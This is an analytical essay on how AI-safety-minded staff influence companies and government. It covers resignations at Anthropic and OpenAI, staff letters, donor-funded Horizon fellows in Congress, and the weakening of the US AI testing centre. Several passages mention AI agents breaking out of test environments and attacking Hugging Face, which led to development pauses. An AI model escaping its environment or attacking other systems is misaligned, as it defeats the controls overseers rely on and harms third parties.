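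In a hostile account of the July letter, The Stanford Review, a student publication, argues that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, used the letter, the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated campaign. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and the Review traces links between their leaders or donors and the movement. These links are a reason to doubt that the letter was a spontaneous revolt. But organisers can prepare a letter, find a venue for it and time its release without changing what its more than 1,300 signatories believe.

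### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon, who had earlier done research at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic after four months there. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes his sincerity easier to believe, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that competitive pressure would lead it to do so later.

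When an Anthropic researcher resigned, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which company leaders then increased by calling for a slowdown themselves.

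Few people who resign can expect as much attention as Coxon received. He had help from the *Wall Street Journal*, which published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, from an account with no followers, according to The Stanford Review. He also spoke out seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, when his warning no longer sounded far-fetched. thezvi reported that Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. His departure attracted much less attention, but it may have delayed the chips slightly if he was hard to replace.

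Coxon's warning also became more credible when two people who had not resigned, and still had jobs to lose, expressed the same worry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks added that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

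Hubinger and Marks hold senior posts, which may have made it safer for them to speak. The blogger thezvi writes that cultural pressure, and sometimes the need for permission, discourages current staff from discussing the risk of extinction, especially at Anthropic. Former employees are freer to talk but lose access to new test results, so their knowledge goes out of date. They also can no longer argue their case inside the company when the next model is ready.

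Whether to stay or leave therefore depends partly on a person's job. A new researcher with no say over decisions gives up little influence by leaving, and the company loses some of the labour that makes its models more capable. If a head of safety resigns, the company may choose a successor who objects less. An employee who stays mainly because a successor might be worse has reason to be careful, since that argument can always be made and is much the same one that Zarkesh thinks kept Anthropic racing.

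Resignations over safety may also leave a company's staff more alike, as the attraction-selection-attrition theory predicts. In another example, reported in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026), David Robinson, who worked on safety, said in October that he had left OpenAI because it was not showing the necessary care. No company publishes enough data to tell whether such resignations have made its remaining staff less cautious.

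### Other explanations for the decisions

Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses better than the staff's convictions do. AI researchers were already worried about extinction in 2022, according to a survey mentioned by Nolan, but those worries had not led to a comparable pause. One attack led to a pause within weeks. Amodei's two reasons for wanting slower progress were the attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. He did not cite Coxon's resignation. When Altman agreed with Amodei, he said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, so the discussions had probably begun before Coxon left.

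Legal pressure may have added to this. A legal group sued OpenAI over the attack, California's attorney general issued a subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission investigated both companies. A company lawyer who cared nothing about extinction might well have recommended a pause. But the White House was not asking for one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes President Trump's rejection of Amodei's proposal.

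Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing for the sale, but thezvi argues that companies trying to profit from fear of AI would hardly discourage their own staff from talking about it. Anthropic's later delay is harder to interpret. The company announced it eleven days after its shares started trading, too late to raise the price of the offering. Its share price then rose 15.9% in a day. Many things can move a share price in a day, but the rise does not suggest that investors punished Anthropic for being careful. If investors reward caution, a purely commercial company might have made the same choice.

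Competition is the easiest explanation for the end of Anthropic's pledge. It can also help explain the pauses, even though it discourages pausing. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of everyone else, and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. In the racing model, a team with a larger lead can take more safety precautions. A leader also loses less ground to its rival if both slow down, which may be why Amodei's public call, Altman's quick agreement and the staff letter came within seven weeks.

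The staff's convictions still had a role, though they may have affected what the companies did more than when they acted. An incident forces executives to respond, but they still have to choose how. After the attack, OpenAI could have repaired the test environment and continued training the same day. Anthropic also had break-outs, but it took its longest announced delay when, by its own account, no incident required one.

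OpenAI could help settle this by publishing what its safety staff had recommended before July, with dates. If executives adopted measures in August that their staff had already drafted, those employees shaped the response, and the attack prompted executives to adopt it. If the staff had asked for the same measures in the spring and executives had refused, the staff's arguments were not enough, and executives acted only after a break-in at another company.

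## What happened when trained people entered government

A government can bind every AI company at once, so changing one government decision may matter more than changing several inside a single company. In Washington, donors pay the salaries of some of the people who help write AI policy. Interviews and published profiles describe what a few of these people worked on, but they rarely show whether a bill or rule would have been different without them.

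### Who pays, and which rules apply

US law normally forbids outsiders from paying a federal official for government work, because the official might feel obliged to return the favour. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows an exception. A non-profit can lend an employee to an agency for up to two years, with a possible extension, and keep paying them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon has used this arrangement to place fellows in both congressional offices and the administration. However, the Act deals mainly with agencies, and members of Congress take in outside fellows under House and Senate rules.

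Someone on loan to an agency is subject to most of the conflict-of-interest laws that cover its permanent staff. They may not work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of the organisation that employs them. Senate rules require people with outside pay who work for the Senate full time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct.

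These rules mainly cover financial interests. A Horizon fellow could not help an agency decide whether to give Horizon a grant, but could work on a law that Horizon's donors want passed, because a donor's opinion about AI is not a financial interest of the fellow or of Horizon. Most of the dispute over these fellowships is about this second kind of work.

### What fellows did in office

Roll Call interviewed two former TechCongress fellows about their work. The Washington Examiner drew on Horizon's profiles of its own fellows. Horizon's director described another case in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023).

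| Fellow | Host office | Work on record | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Houed, TechCongress | Speaker of the House | A bill to extend broadband, an antitrust report on digital markets | AI policy at the Commerce Department |
| Lars Erik Schonander, TechCongress | Senate Small Business Committee | Proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research programme | – |
| Horizon fellow | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Support for export controls | Offer to continue in government |
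| Horizon fellow | Bureau of Industry and Security | Research on export controls and the combined risks of AI and biology | Offer to continue in government |
| Horizon fellow | Department of Health and Human Services | Helping to run the free COVID test and mask programme | – |

Only the two Horizon fellows who worked on export controls clearly dealt with the risks of powerful AI during their fellowships. Houed had hoped to work on consumer protection, and her AI work came later, at the Commerce Department. An evaluator who tracked her only during the fellowship would have missed the most relevant part of her career. Schonander was briefing congressional staff on technology for a non-profit before he joined TechCongress, so the fellowship probably changed his path less.

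None of the five had the authority to decide on the laws or controls they worked on. A fellow who drafts a bill chooses what goes into the first version, which has some influence because later readers tend to amend a text instead of starting again. A fellow may also choose which experts the office hears from and which questions a senator asks at a hearing. But a committee chair decides whether the bill moves forward, members of both chambers vote on it, and the president can veto it. Houed told Roll Call that a person's place in the hierarchy, such as a leadership post or a seat on the right committee, mattered more than good ideas.

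The best-documented case in which a trained person may have influenced an AI bill comes from the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While a Horizon fellow worked there, Banks's staff and the staff of Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wrote joint letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given US customers priority over foreign customers in buying the most advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

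The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. If the fellow did write it, the fellow had access to an important draft but may not have changed Banks's decision. Many senators who worry about China support chip controls, and Banks might have introduced a similar bill anyway. His staff would have to be asked what they had planned before the fellow arrived and who had suggested the idea.

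Supporting export controls is also different from being careful about releasing an AI model. Controls slow foreign developers, which could give US companies a longer lead. In the racing model in the theory section, a developer with a longer lead takes more precautions. But a US company could instead use its lead to build a more powerful AI model sooner, and Chinese developers might take fewer precautions in order to catch up.

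### Effects that take decades

Donors paid for experts to work in Congress long before AI safety became a common concern. TechCongress' founder modelled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellowships for health professionals, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run fellowships for scientists in Congress since 1973. Rush Holt, a physicist, came to Capitol Hill as a science fellow in 1982, won a House seat in 1998 and held it for sixteen years.

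Holt's case shows that an adviser can become a decision-maker, and that this can take sixteen years. It can't show that the fellowship caused his election, because a physicist willing to leave a university for Congress may have been heading for politics already. The People Lab's comparison of fellows with rejected finalists found an effect on government employment that lasted at least eight years, but it didn't measure what people did in their jobs.

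Someone who expects very powerful AI within five years can't wait for another fellow to rise to Congress, as Rush Holt did. On that view, nearly all the value of today's fellowships has to come from advice fellows give while they are still junior.

### The objection to donor-paid staff

Politico brought the donors' role to wide attention in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. In December, Bordelon (2023), in *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult*, described billionaires' money flowing into Washington to influence how the White House and Congress regulate AI. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* went further and said effective altruism's followers were "dominating" official thinking about AI.

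Critics argue that a wealthy person with strong opinions about a law should not be able to pay for staff in the office that writes it, even if no fellow breaks a rule. Voters who dislike the result can remove the senator but not the donor. Registered lobbyists have to disclose whom they work for and make their case from outside, while fellows attend the meetings where staff discuss a draft, see the letters that lobbyists send and may write the replies. The donor doesn't need to instruct fellows if the programme attracts people who already share the donor's worries.

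Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, saying the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, where they might write the laws that govern it. That description doesn't quite fit Horizon, a non-profit that got its early money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, but the foundation's founders do have financial ties to the industry. The foundation committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. According to Forbes estimates cited in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Open Philanthropy's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also own up to 0.8% of Anthropic through a non-profit. That stake would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

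Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. It is also unclear which policies would raise their value. A rule that delayed every frontier model could reduce Anthropic's profits, while a rule that small competitors could not afford to follow might increase them. An official judging a fellow's advice would need to know about the shares and consider both possibilities.

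The same donors also paid for other sources of advice. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny founded that centre, later ran the RAND Corporation and for a time sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023 he told RAND staff that their analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. Horizon fellows can spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress. A legislator might therefore hear similar advice from a think tank, an expert witness and a fellow, and mistake it for three independent opinions, as could also happen with advisers who all took the same course.

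Some critics also say this network drew Washington's attention away from harm that AI already causes and towards the risk of human extinction. Congress has limited time, so a hearing on rogue superintelligence leaves less of it for problems such as software that rejects job applicants unfairly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put this criticism to Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, who replied that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda. The subjects he mentioned included auditing AI tools for equity, which addresses a present harm, and technology infrastructure in Africa.

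A few examples can't show whether attention shifted overall. Researchers could count hearings and bills by subject in offices before and after they hosted a fellow, and compare them with similar offices that had none. No one seems to have published such a count. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would complicate the comparison, because legislators became interested in advanced AI around the time the first Horizon fellows arrived.

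### How Horizon defends the arrangement

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and lets the host direct each fellow's work. Its fundraising rule is to refuse money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to obtain a particular policy. By November 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also hosted fellows. Some fellows have published essays that reject predictions of an AI apocalypse or warn against heavy regulation.

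This is good evidence that Horizon doesn't enforce a single opinion. The partisan balance is weaker evidence, because both parties contain people who want tighter control of AI chips. If people who worry about AI are the most likely to apply, an organisation can also end up with like-minded fellows without screening for opinions. Publishing anonymous survey results on what applicants and fellows think about AI risk would show how much their views vary.

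Horizon's defence also weakens one argument for funding it. If Horizon doesn't select people for their concern about AI risk, a donor can't assume that its placements make government more safety-minded. They may only make it better informed. That should be enough for a donor who wants technically competent government, but not for one who hopes to slow AI down.

Supporters' stronger argument is that a fellow paid by a foundation is less of a problem than a senator briefed only by Nvidia or OpenAI. An office with no one who understands AI still has to decide how to vote, and the people most ready to explain a bill are lobbyists for the companies it would regulate. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that government can't rely only on companies to govern such important technologies. TechCongress' founder started his programme because, as a congressional staffer, he felt overwhelmed as technology questions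 piled up and found few experts to ask.

The comparison is fair if those are the only two choices, but Congress could also pay for experts itself, as it did through its Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs its own permanent expertise. Until it has that, Congress could reduce the conflict by paying fellows from a common fund whose donors don't know which offices benefit. Offices could also publish who pays each fellow next to the bills the fellow worked on.

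Some Horizon fellows come straight from large AI companies, which raises a similar worry about the industry. Zwetsloot answered that former employees are sometimes among a company's harshest critics. Several people who left OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description, but others may hope to return to a company that pays several times a government salary.

### Effective altruism as a political target

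In 2026 the argument about donors became part of a larger political fight over effective altruism. The Standard traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. The movement's main causes are now global poverty, the treatment of farmed animals and catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism.

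David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, was attacking AI safety groups well before then. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Sacks and Albergotti could both be right, because a rule can help a company even when its supporters there sincerely believe in it.

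The attacks spread after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Sacks called organisations linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules could handicap the United States against other countries. Trump called the whole danger a hoax.

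The following week, a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The memo was therefore not a statement of government policy, although some later reports called it "a White House memo". It said the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused it of caring more about foreigners than citizens and more about shrimp than families. It named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. It also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying them directly to Amodei.

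Three days later, opponents of Amodei were circulating another document, meant for Trump to read before he and Amodei had dinner. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, reported that it focused on Amodei's Democratic connections and his criticism of the president. Nobody has established who wrote it. The parts of both documents that Axios quoted were about people's values and loyalties, and gave no reason to dismiss concerns about the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

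Partisan outlets have extended the accusation to training programmes. The Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication, alleges that donors pay organisers to convert undergraduates and then give loyal members a better chance of jobs, including in government bodies that oversee AI. Steven Pinker, a faculty adviser to the Harvard group it investigated, told the Salient he knew of no ideological test for the group's fellowships. The article shows how critics see the route from campus to government, but it does not show that a government employer preferred anyone for their beliefs.

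Defending the movement in an interview with Fortune (2025), Adelstein said that a risk AI developers also take seriously shouldn't be dismissed because some wealthy people agree about it. Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a Spanish version of his reply to the administration, cites an estimate that donations to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell will save more than 340,000 lives. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that the movement's global health work has received much more money than its AI work. Other defenders stressed that the movement has no leader and that its members disagree.

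Adelstein's answer deals with the evidence about AI, which the critics mostly avoided. Singer and Robinson show that the movement does more than worry about AI. But a donor who spends most of their money on malaria can still have a great deal of influence over AI policy, where the sums are smaller and few people have the expertise to object. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial carried by the Hindustan Times, called the administration's criticism too crude. It credited effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress, but said they had probably sped it up by helping to start more competing companies. It also warned that their moral calculations can lead to strange conclusions.

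The movement has critics beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. Anthropic's leaders have also kept their distance, and both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists. When a fellow joins a government office, a connection with the movement, or merely with its donors, may now lead colleagues to dismiss a sound warning. That would lower *v* in the theory section's formula, the chance that a person's presence changes a decision.

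### How politics can undo a placement

In February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed many federal workers who were on probation or in short-term posts. They included some Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists who spend a year in an agency, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. The administration also closed 18F, a team of software specialists inside the General Services Administration. Temporary staff are among the easiest to dismiss, so a programme that relies on one-year government posts risks having its people dismissed, and its placement figures don't measure that risk.

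The same administration later started hiring technologists again. In April 2026, it announced 17 new fellows for ten agencies. Three went to the federal cybersecurity agency and two to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre. Others went to work on passports, geothermal energy and bridges. The number of fellows can recover within a year or so, but new fellows have to learn for themselves which results an agency distrusts and whom to call when something goes wrong.

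A president can't dismiss fellows in Congress, and cuts to an agency's payroll don't affect those whose salaries come from a non-profit. But fellows depend on their host, who may lose an election or a committee seat.

The US government's AI testing centre lost its leaders and much of its independence within a few months. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

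| Date in 2026 | What happened at the centre |
|---|---|
| April | The White House asks Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he becomes director |
| April | Chris Fall takes over |
| May | The centre announces work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and the White House tells it to remove the announcement |
| June | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models |
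| July | Fall resigns after three months |
| October | The administration plans to move three senior officials to the White House |
| November | Staff are reporting to the White House, and the centre has no permanent leader |

Burns is the clearest example of a successful placement that achieved nothing. His experience at a frontier company qualified him for the top post in the body that tests its models, but it also made him unacceptable to the administration. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. A programme that counted placements could still have recorded him as an outstanding success.

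Interference with the centre's publications may matter more than the change of directors. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that the centre's staff kept testing models and working with other agencies after the order to stop publishing. The government still had their expertise, but Congress, researchers and the public could no longer see their findings, and would have trouble finding out if officials ignored a serious danger that testers had reported.

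CNA, relaying a report by The Information, quoted a White House official who said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. This could help the testers, because an official who reports to the White House may need only hours to reach someone with the authority to decide, while one in a small Commerce Department unit might have to persuade several layers of managers. But the testers now answer to politicians who may not want an inconvenient result, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described this worry about independence.

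The struggle was not simply between supporters and opponents of safety. The national cyber director wanted national security to play a larger part in testing, while Sacks warned that excessive testing by anyone would slow innovation. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's role. According to Straight Arrow News, a Commerce Department order in June made Anthropic block foreign users from its two strongest models on national security grounds. The administration was therefore willing to restrict powerful models, even though it had forced out a director with links to Anthropic. The people behind the order were not necessarily safety-minded in the sense used here, because they may have worried more about foreign rivals than about the models themselves.

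In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton's task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). An adviser who can explain a test result to the task force might have more influence in those four months than in several ordinary years. But the White House would have to trust that adviser, which rules out many of the people AI safety programmes have trained.

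### Britain hired its own experts

In 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute and recruited researchers directly from universities and AI companies, offering them more than civil servants usually earn. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Direct government employment removes most of the objection to donor funding, because taxpayers pay the salaries and ministers answer for the results. It also lets people stay long enough to apply what they learn from one model to the next, which a fellow who leaves after a year can't do. But researchers from the same few companies and fellowships may still share the same assumptions, and a former employee may judge an old employer too kindly or too harshly.

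The British institute has had a steadier few years than the US centre. Both have had government staff of their own, so the difference lies more in political support. British ministers have kept backing their institute, though in 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and concentrated its work on crime and national security. A future minister could reduce the institute much further.

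The institute also can't stop a release. It can only warn companies and the government, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. Parliament could change this by establishing the institute in law, with a director on a fixed term, a duty to publish its findings and a power to require tests. Congress could do the same for the US centre. Federal judges could act on what they learned in their economics courses partly because no president could dismiss them for it. The head of the US testing centre, who held the post for four days, had no such protection.
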